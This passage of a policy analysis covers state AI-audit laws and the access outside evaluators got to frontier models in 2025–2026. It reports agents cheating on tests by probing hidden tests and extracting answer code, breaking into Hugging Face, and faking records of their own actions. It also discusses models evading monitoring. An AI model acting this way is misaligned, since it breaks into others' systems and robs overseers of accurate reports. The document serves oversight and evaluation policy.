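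AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. The same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The bill's independence rules are stricter than Illinois's in some respects (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A registered auditor can't review its own earlier work for the company. It can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. Its staff also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

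The auditor must also describe the limits of the audit, including "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". An auditor who asked to run a model and got only documents would have to say so in the report. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

### Do the California laws cover model testing?

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" set up for an AI system or model, where these are "necessary for compliance with state law". An external evaluator who gives a model 100 hacking tasks and counts how many it solves is measuring the model itself rather than these controls, and so doesn't have to register. Neither law gives that evaluator a right of access.

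Tests of safeguards are harder to classify. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to filter out requests for help with weapons, then hires a firm to try to get past the filter. The filter is a system set up for a model, and SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework, so the filter is arguably necessary for compliance with state law. From 2029 the firm might need to register before it could sell that test in California. The agency can make regulations under AB 1405 and should settle this early, since small testing groups could otherwise turn down useful work for fear of breaking the law.

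It is similarly unclear whether California's rules for auditors cover an Illinois audit conducted in California. "State law" probably means California law, because auditors must list, when they register, the California laws under which they work. If so, the rules don't cover an audit of compliance with the Illinois Act alone. But the two states' framework duties are nearly identical, and a developer may well ask for one report on both. California's rules would cover that report from 2029. It would also be more informative than a report under either state's rules alone would have to be, because California requires the auditor to disclose gaps in its access and Illinois requires the developer to publish the report.

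SB 813 comes closer to covering model testing than AB 1405, since it describes verification organisations as experts in the risks of models and requests information about their benchmarks. It also explicitly lets them register without conducting compliance audits. A group that only tests models might therefore qualify, but this is uncertain because the definitions describe a verification organisation as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits.

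According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft's definition of a covered audit also included assessing an AI system or model against an "advanced safety standard". Covered audits could then have included capability tests if a standard called for them. The enacted definition leaves out assessments against such a standard.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. House Bill 797 told a legislative commission to study whether the state should create a framework for verification organisations and whether to license them. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*,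 the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

### The arguments over audits

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave input on the Illinois bill, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' finances. Those firms risk their reputations on each audit they sign, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example is less reassuring than the group intends, because the risk to Andersen's reputation didn't prevent the fraud. Financial auditors can also work from settled rules about what counts as revenue or debt, while AI auditors have no equally settled rule for how hard a developer should try to make a model succeed at hacking in tests.

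Two of the companies that would need audits sided with the supporters. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), described the Illinois law as part of a move toward a common national baseline. The company also endorsed both California bills in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane argued for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and said OpenAI would support state laws that strengthen the wider safety ecosystem until Congress acts. A large developer also has a commercial reason to prefer one baseline to many different state rules.

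Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the technology industry's lobbying against the Illinois bill, according to the NYU Stern Center. Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that a legal duty protects careful companies from pressure to cut back their safety work, and that argument applies at least as well to audits. A voluntary audit costs money and may produce bad publicity, so a company that commissions one is at a disadvantage unless its rivals have to do the same.

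The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group that opposed the California bills, said they would create a state auditing regime before the necessary infrastructure existed and add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. In its *Letter to California’s Senate Appropriations Committee Regarding AB 1405* (2025), BSA had objected to an earlier version of that bill on similar grounds, calling the auditing ecosystem immature.

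It is fair to call the auditing profession young, but this is a weak objection to the laws California enacted. SB 813 gives the agency until 2028 to write criteria and directs it to consider existing standards and align with them where practicable. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Neither law requires anyone to commission an audit, so a company that thinks the profession is too young can wait.

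The objection is much stronger against Illinois, where developers can't wait. NetChoice, another industry group, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that companies would face penalties of up to $3 million even though there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. The dates support this. The first Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for deciding how to recognise verification organisations. California's registry doesn't have to open until a year later, so a developer choosing its first auditor will probably have no official list to consult.

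Even so, the lack of standards matters less for the audit that Illinois requires than for a test of the model. An auditor can check whether a company ran the 100 tasks it promised, and who approved the release, with methods already used to audit other kinds of company. NetChoice's argument would be much stronger if the Act required auditors to certify that the model was safe.

### How much assurance would the Illinois audit give?

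*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. These levels are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues propose for evaluators.

| Level | Duration | Access and methods | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
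| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with chains of thought and logits; the auditor's own tests; some internal documents and interviews | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and gaps between documents and actual practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; interviews across the company; reruns of some internal evaluations | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
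| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verification of the computing hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for facts the auditor can't see. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered, which should let it catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. AAL-4 is meant to remain reliable even if a company tries to deceive its auditors, and might be suitable for verifying an agreement between the United States and China. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described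 AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

The scale also reflects how much of a company the auditor sees. An audit can be right about one product and still mislead readers about the company, which may run a riskier model internally. The paper calls this an abstraction error. The Illinois audit does well here because a developer's framework has to cover all its frontier models, including those it uses only internally, and the auditor has to assess the company's controls in detail. That is broader than an AAL-1 audit of a single system, and the auditor's right to unredacted documents resembles AAL-2.

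For a capability score, however, an audit that met only the legal minimum would fall below AAL-1. Even an AAL-1 auditor queries the model and runs its own tests, and an Illinois auditor probably can't insist on doing either. If the developer's elicitation was weak, an AAL-1 auditor with decent tools might get a high score within a few weeks, while an Illinois auditor could only criticise the developer's method.

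If the auditor also rescored the transcripts and interviewed the staff who ran the tests, the audit would probably be more informative than AAL-1 about whether the developer followed its own procedures. It wouldn't reach AAL-2 without grey-box access and reruns of the tests. AAL-2 also has stronger independence rules than the Illinois Act, such as limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client's money.

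A developer could still commission an AAL-2 audit and file the report in Illinois, since the Act sets only a minimum. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1. Illinois's maximum penalty for a first failure to have any audit is also about $1 million.

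## What outside evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders have tested frontier models for years, though Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028. The oldest report on METR's list of evaluations covers GPT-4 and Claude and dates from March 2023. Since then, evaluators have mostly run their own tests, usually over a few days to three weeks, or reviewed developers' documents. None of the evaluators' accounts discussed below describes an outsider rerunning a developer's own capability test and publishing both scores.

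### The baseline in November 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight developers, using the developers' published material and survey answers. The table shows five of the eight. The duration for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from miclchen.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Risks tested | Deepest access | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
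| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | Early versions, through an API | Less than a week |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups | Biology, chemistry, cyber, automated AI research, deception | Helpful-only version without filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Autonomy, cyber, weapons, societal risks | Ordinary version with safety filters off | Three to five weeks |
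| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Not stated | Helpful-only version | More than five weeks |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The last two columns show the most that any one tester received. OpenAI named nine groups, but it may have given only one of them the helpful-only version. One of the nine was the red team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, so it is doubtful that the team would qualify as an independent evaluator under the EU Code.

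xAI's answer is the only one in the table that clearly exceeds the Code's example of 20 business days. Since xAI didn't name its testers, nobody outside the company can ask them to confirm it. xAI also said that it released the same version that the final round of tests had covered, which avoids the problem of testing one model and selling another.

No company in the comparison reported giving outsiders access to fine-tuning, logits, activations or gradients. The deepest access reported was to query a helpful-only version of a model, which is AL1 on the scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed two months later. Google and xAI capped evaluators' queries, though at higher levels than for customers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported giving evaluators a helpful-only version with no query caps, and let them publish after release without its approval.

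### Tests of newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic continued to bring in outside evaluators in 2026. The table covers five cases whose terms are at least partly public. The first two come from miclchen, who compiled quotations from system cards with the help of an AI model and advises readers to check the originals. The others come from METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 system card, and METR's (2026) summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5. A dash marks a detail that miclchen or METR doesn't give.

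| Model | Outsider | Risk | What it received | Time | Where the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | UK AI Security Institute | – | – | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio | Biology | Two versions from before release | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR | Loss of control, including automated AI research | The final version, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought | – | METR's own post, which OpenAI approved |
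| Claude Opus 5, July | Dyno Therapeutics | Biological design | The model's answers, for grading | Not applicable | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | METR | Automated AI research | API access | 10 business days | METR's own post and Anthropic's system card, in a text Anthropic could edit |

SecureBio's eight days ran from Thursday 2 April to the following Thursday, so they included a weekend.

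There were other outside tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has a section on the UK AI Security Institute's testing of cyber safeguards, and Forkast reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, has sections on testing by METR and the UK institute, according to a review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards. Such tests show how easily a criminal could get access to the model's abilities, but they don't check the developer's measurement of those abilities.

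Google and Meta went furthest beyond the baseline, through a different kind of study. In early 2026 they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot that led to METR's Frontier Risk Report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. This was deeper access than Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta, which had not previously mentioned outside testing, let METR test models that the public couldn't use. METR also lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. None of this shows how outsiders tested the later models that Google, Meta and xAI sold to the public.

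### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas METR had only an earlier version of GPT-4.5. OpenAI also provided the raw chains of thought and a "railfree" version, probably one with fewer safety restrictions. It gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for outside assessors, and updated its answers to METR's questionnaire about the company's models and practices.

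METR ran a new test of the model on METR's own software tasks and also reviewed documents. It found the model cheating in ways that would have been hard to spot from a final score. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR still judged, partly from OpenAI's benchmark scores, that the model fell below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

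METR's post doesn't mention any request that OpenAI refused, but it does describe a limit of this kind of access. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's misbehavior. If a later model misbehaved less, though, it might have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine which, because an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

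SB 53 took effect between this evaluation and the one that METR did of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but OpenAI's right to approve METR's text didn't change.

### From ten days of API access to a wider study

METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had API access for ten business days, half the 20 that the Code gives as an example, and tested the model on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

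METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. A right to edit is broader than a right to redact, since an editor can soften a sentence without removing any facts. The sign-off meant METR didn't have to endorse anything it didn't believe, but readers can't see what changed between the drafts.

The summary states that METR's work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, but this caveat is easy to miss in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The card's executive summary says that Anthropic's internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". The statement about external testing is accurate, but a test too weak to detect a doubling could also produce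 consistent findings. A reader who saw only the executive summary might think that METR had checked the threshold.

METR looked at the same subject with much more access that autumn. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up the company's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. METR's figure and Anthropic's threshold may not measure quite the same thing, but if they are comparable, the central estimate is just below the threshold and the upper end is well above it. Readers hadn't learned from the evaluation based on ten days of API access that the margin was so narrow. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross its threshold for automated research.

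Other experts can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These terms are better for readers than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, because readers can tell how much of the argument is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Someone else might reach a figure above 2 from the same evidence.

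### When the evaluator runs out of time

The UK AI Security Institute had no more time with Anthropic's models in February 2026 than in September 2025. According to miclchen, Anthropic gave the institute Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, which the company described as "fairly short notice". The institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about a week with each of the two Opus models.

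Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, before the model's release on 5 February. It has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It did not have time to develop new experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

Apollo's decision not to reach a formal conclusion was more useful to readers than a hurried finding that the model seemed safe would have been. But it also makes outside evaluations harder to count, because a developer could still truthfully say that Apollo was "involved", the word SB 53 uses.

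### The records METR obtained from OpenAI in August 2026

Outside evaluators received the largest set of raw records in any of these cases after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the researchers received on each visit.

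| Visit | Transcripts | Computing limit, in tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285, which OpenAI had selected | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | The same set | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | A broader, overlapping set of 1,196 | 400 million |

The two sets contained about 1,300 different transcripts, all with raw chains of thought. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff and used roughly $400,000 of free API credits.

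OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It had compiled the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the researchers couldn't tell how much other activity the search had missed. They pointed this out in a draft, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them the broader set. To check it, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An outsider re-analysing a capability score could similarly take a random sample from the developer's list of all its test runs and check that the transcripts are there.

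The records were harder to analyze than to obtain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Its agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, including some errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time. The researchers say they can't rule out that the model misled them. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked some records of their own actions, though the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot.

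According to The Decoder, METR had said before the investigation that investigators should ideally be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR received the transcripts and interviewed staff, but it couldn't run the main model involved, which was internal. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. METR had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems, but it could request more data, and OpenAI supplied several extra datasets.

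OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, with paraphrases for some of the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

This was a re-analysis of records, although it examined the agents' behaviour and not a capability score. It weakens the objection that sharing logs is too much work. OpenAI handed over about 1,300 long transcripts within three weeks, during an emergency, so a developer would have trouble making that objection about the transcripts of 100 hacking tasks. But OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to cooperate after a public incident, and a developer with a reassuring score has much less to gain from letting outsiders look for mistakes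 in it.

### Who runs whose tests

According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, outside groups sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and Anthropic reproduced them and compared them with its own investigations. This is good practice because it lets a developer confirm a problem before fixing it and check whether the problem survives in the final version. But it checks only the outside groups' findings, not the developer's own figures, which a sceptical outsider would want reproduced.

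Outsiders also write tests that developers run themselves. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied one of these tests, in which the model had to design RNA sequences. Anthropic ran the model eight times, with a two-hour limit on tool use, and sent the answers to Dyno, which graded them with the rubric it uses for human candidates. A fault in Anthropic's scoring code couldn't have affected those grades, but weak elicitation could have, because Anthropic chose the prompts, tools and time limit.

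One score in the same card would be worth reproducing. Anthropic treats a result above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other. A small change in scoring, or ordinary variation between runs, could put the first score below 0.80. That wouldn't have changed the safeguards, because Anthropic already treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. The company argues that the exact result matters less once the protections are in place. That is reasonable for this threshold, but the argument doesn't apply to the next one, for novel weapons, which Anthropic concluded the model had not crossed.

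Some of these tests would be fairly easy for an outsider to rerun. SecureBio helped develop the virology tasks and co-wrote a test that asks questions about virology images. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the image test, and human experts averaged 0.221. SecureBio has already run its own biology evaluations on unreleased models, including GPT-5.5. To reproduce the image result, it would need Anthropic's prompts and settings and the version of the model that produced the score. It would have to ask Anthropic which version to use, because Anthropic tested several and reported the highest score.

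The closest example of an outside evaluator rerunning a developer's test, with both scores published, is still OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. OpenAI reported a score of more than 25%, and Epoch AI reported about 10%. But the test conditions may have differed, and FrontierMath tests mathematics, not a dangerous capability.

Document reviews have produced some of the plainest criticism. To review Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR received materials including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal test suites for AI research ability. METR still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, because it could identify gaps in the argument without rerunning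 the tests.

### The developers' explanations

According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions in the October study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is more convincing here than it would be for most capability tests, because evidence about how a company speeds up its own research would be far more useful to a competitor than, for example, the number of attempts a model had at a hacking task.

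OpenAI also cited intellectual property when it limited the quotations in the August report. It said METR couldn't run the internal model because, after the incident, the company had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. Even an outsider with the same access as staff couldn't have run it. The precaution made sense for a model that had just helped attack another company, but it also prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

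Some limits were practical. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct exact times for all the agents' actions with the time and computing available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute on data retention, OpenAI offered not to keep evaluators' data before release, on request, "if technically feasible".

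That offer may become harder to keep. OpenAI has since tightened security around GPT-6 Astra and similar models inside the company, with encrypted versions, stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the models do, including their chains of thought. If OpenAI monitored outside evaluators' tests in the same way, it would need the evaluators' permission under the EU Code to store or analyse what they typed.

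Another reason Anthropic gave for testing Claude Opus 5 less was that the model didn't advance beyond Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological evaluations, without expert probing sessions or trials with human participants. This reasoning resembles the Code's exemption for similarly safe or safer models. To use that exemption, Anthropic would have to account for the virology image test, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. It could call the increase minor and point to other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in biology.

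### What the laws changed

Outside testing at the leading developers began without these laws. Twelve reports on METR's list involved a partnership with a developer, and all 12 concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Eight of them came out before the Commission published the EU Code in July 2025.

METR's evaluation time also grew before the laws applied, according to miclchen's compilation. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, about a week each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and at least 15 days with o3 that April. Its three-week evaluation of GPT-5 began on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the final Code. OpenAI may have had the earlier drafts in mind, but no duty applied yet. Since then, METR has had two weeks each for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 5.5. That is about half the 20 business days the Code gives as an example, which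 suggests that the example has not become normal practice.

Developers also disclosed these details early. OpenAI published the seven-day figure for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and its system card gave the date the UK institute received the model. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR had full reasoning traces for GPT-5 in August 2025, so access to raw chains of thought wasn't a new concession in 2026.

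Meta is the best evidence that outside evaluators can get deeper access without a legal duty. It refused to sign the Code, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to use an outside evaluator, yet Meta let METR test its most capable internal models. Other events explain some of the access better than legislation does. OpenAI brought METR in after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier", and immediately afterward reports that METR and another group, Frontier Design, had tested it.

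The laws have had some visible effect on Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which refer to the Frontier Compliance Framework that the company wrote for SB 53, the EU Code and other rules. *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents its main risk tests as following both that framework and the company's older voluntary policy. The outside tests, however, look much like earlier ones.

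It is too early to say that the Code has failed to lengthen outside tests. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, and they have released few flagship models since then. Its officials can also see Model Reports that the public can't. A ten-day test also doesn't prove a breach. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be as capable as Mythos 5.1 at AI research, or slightly more capable, and METR had tested Mythos 5.1 for its release three weeks earlier. If Anthropic could show that the difference was minor and that the model met the Code's other conditions, it might not have needed an outside evaluator for that risk.
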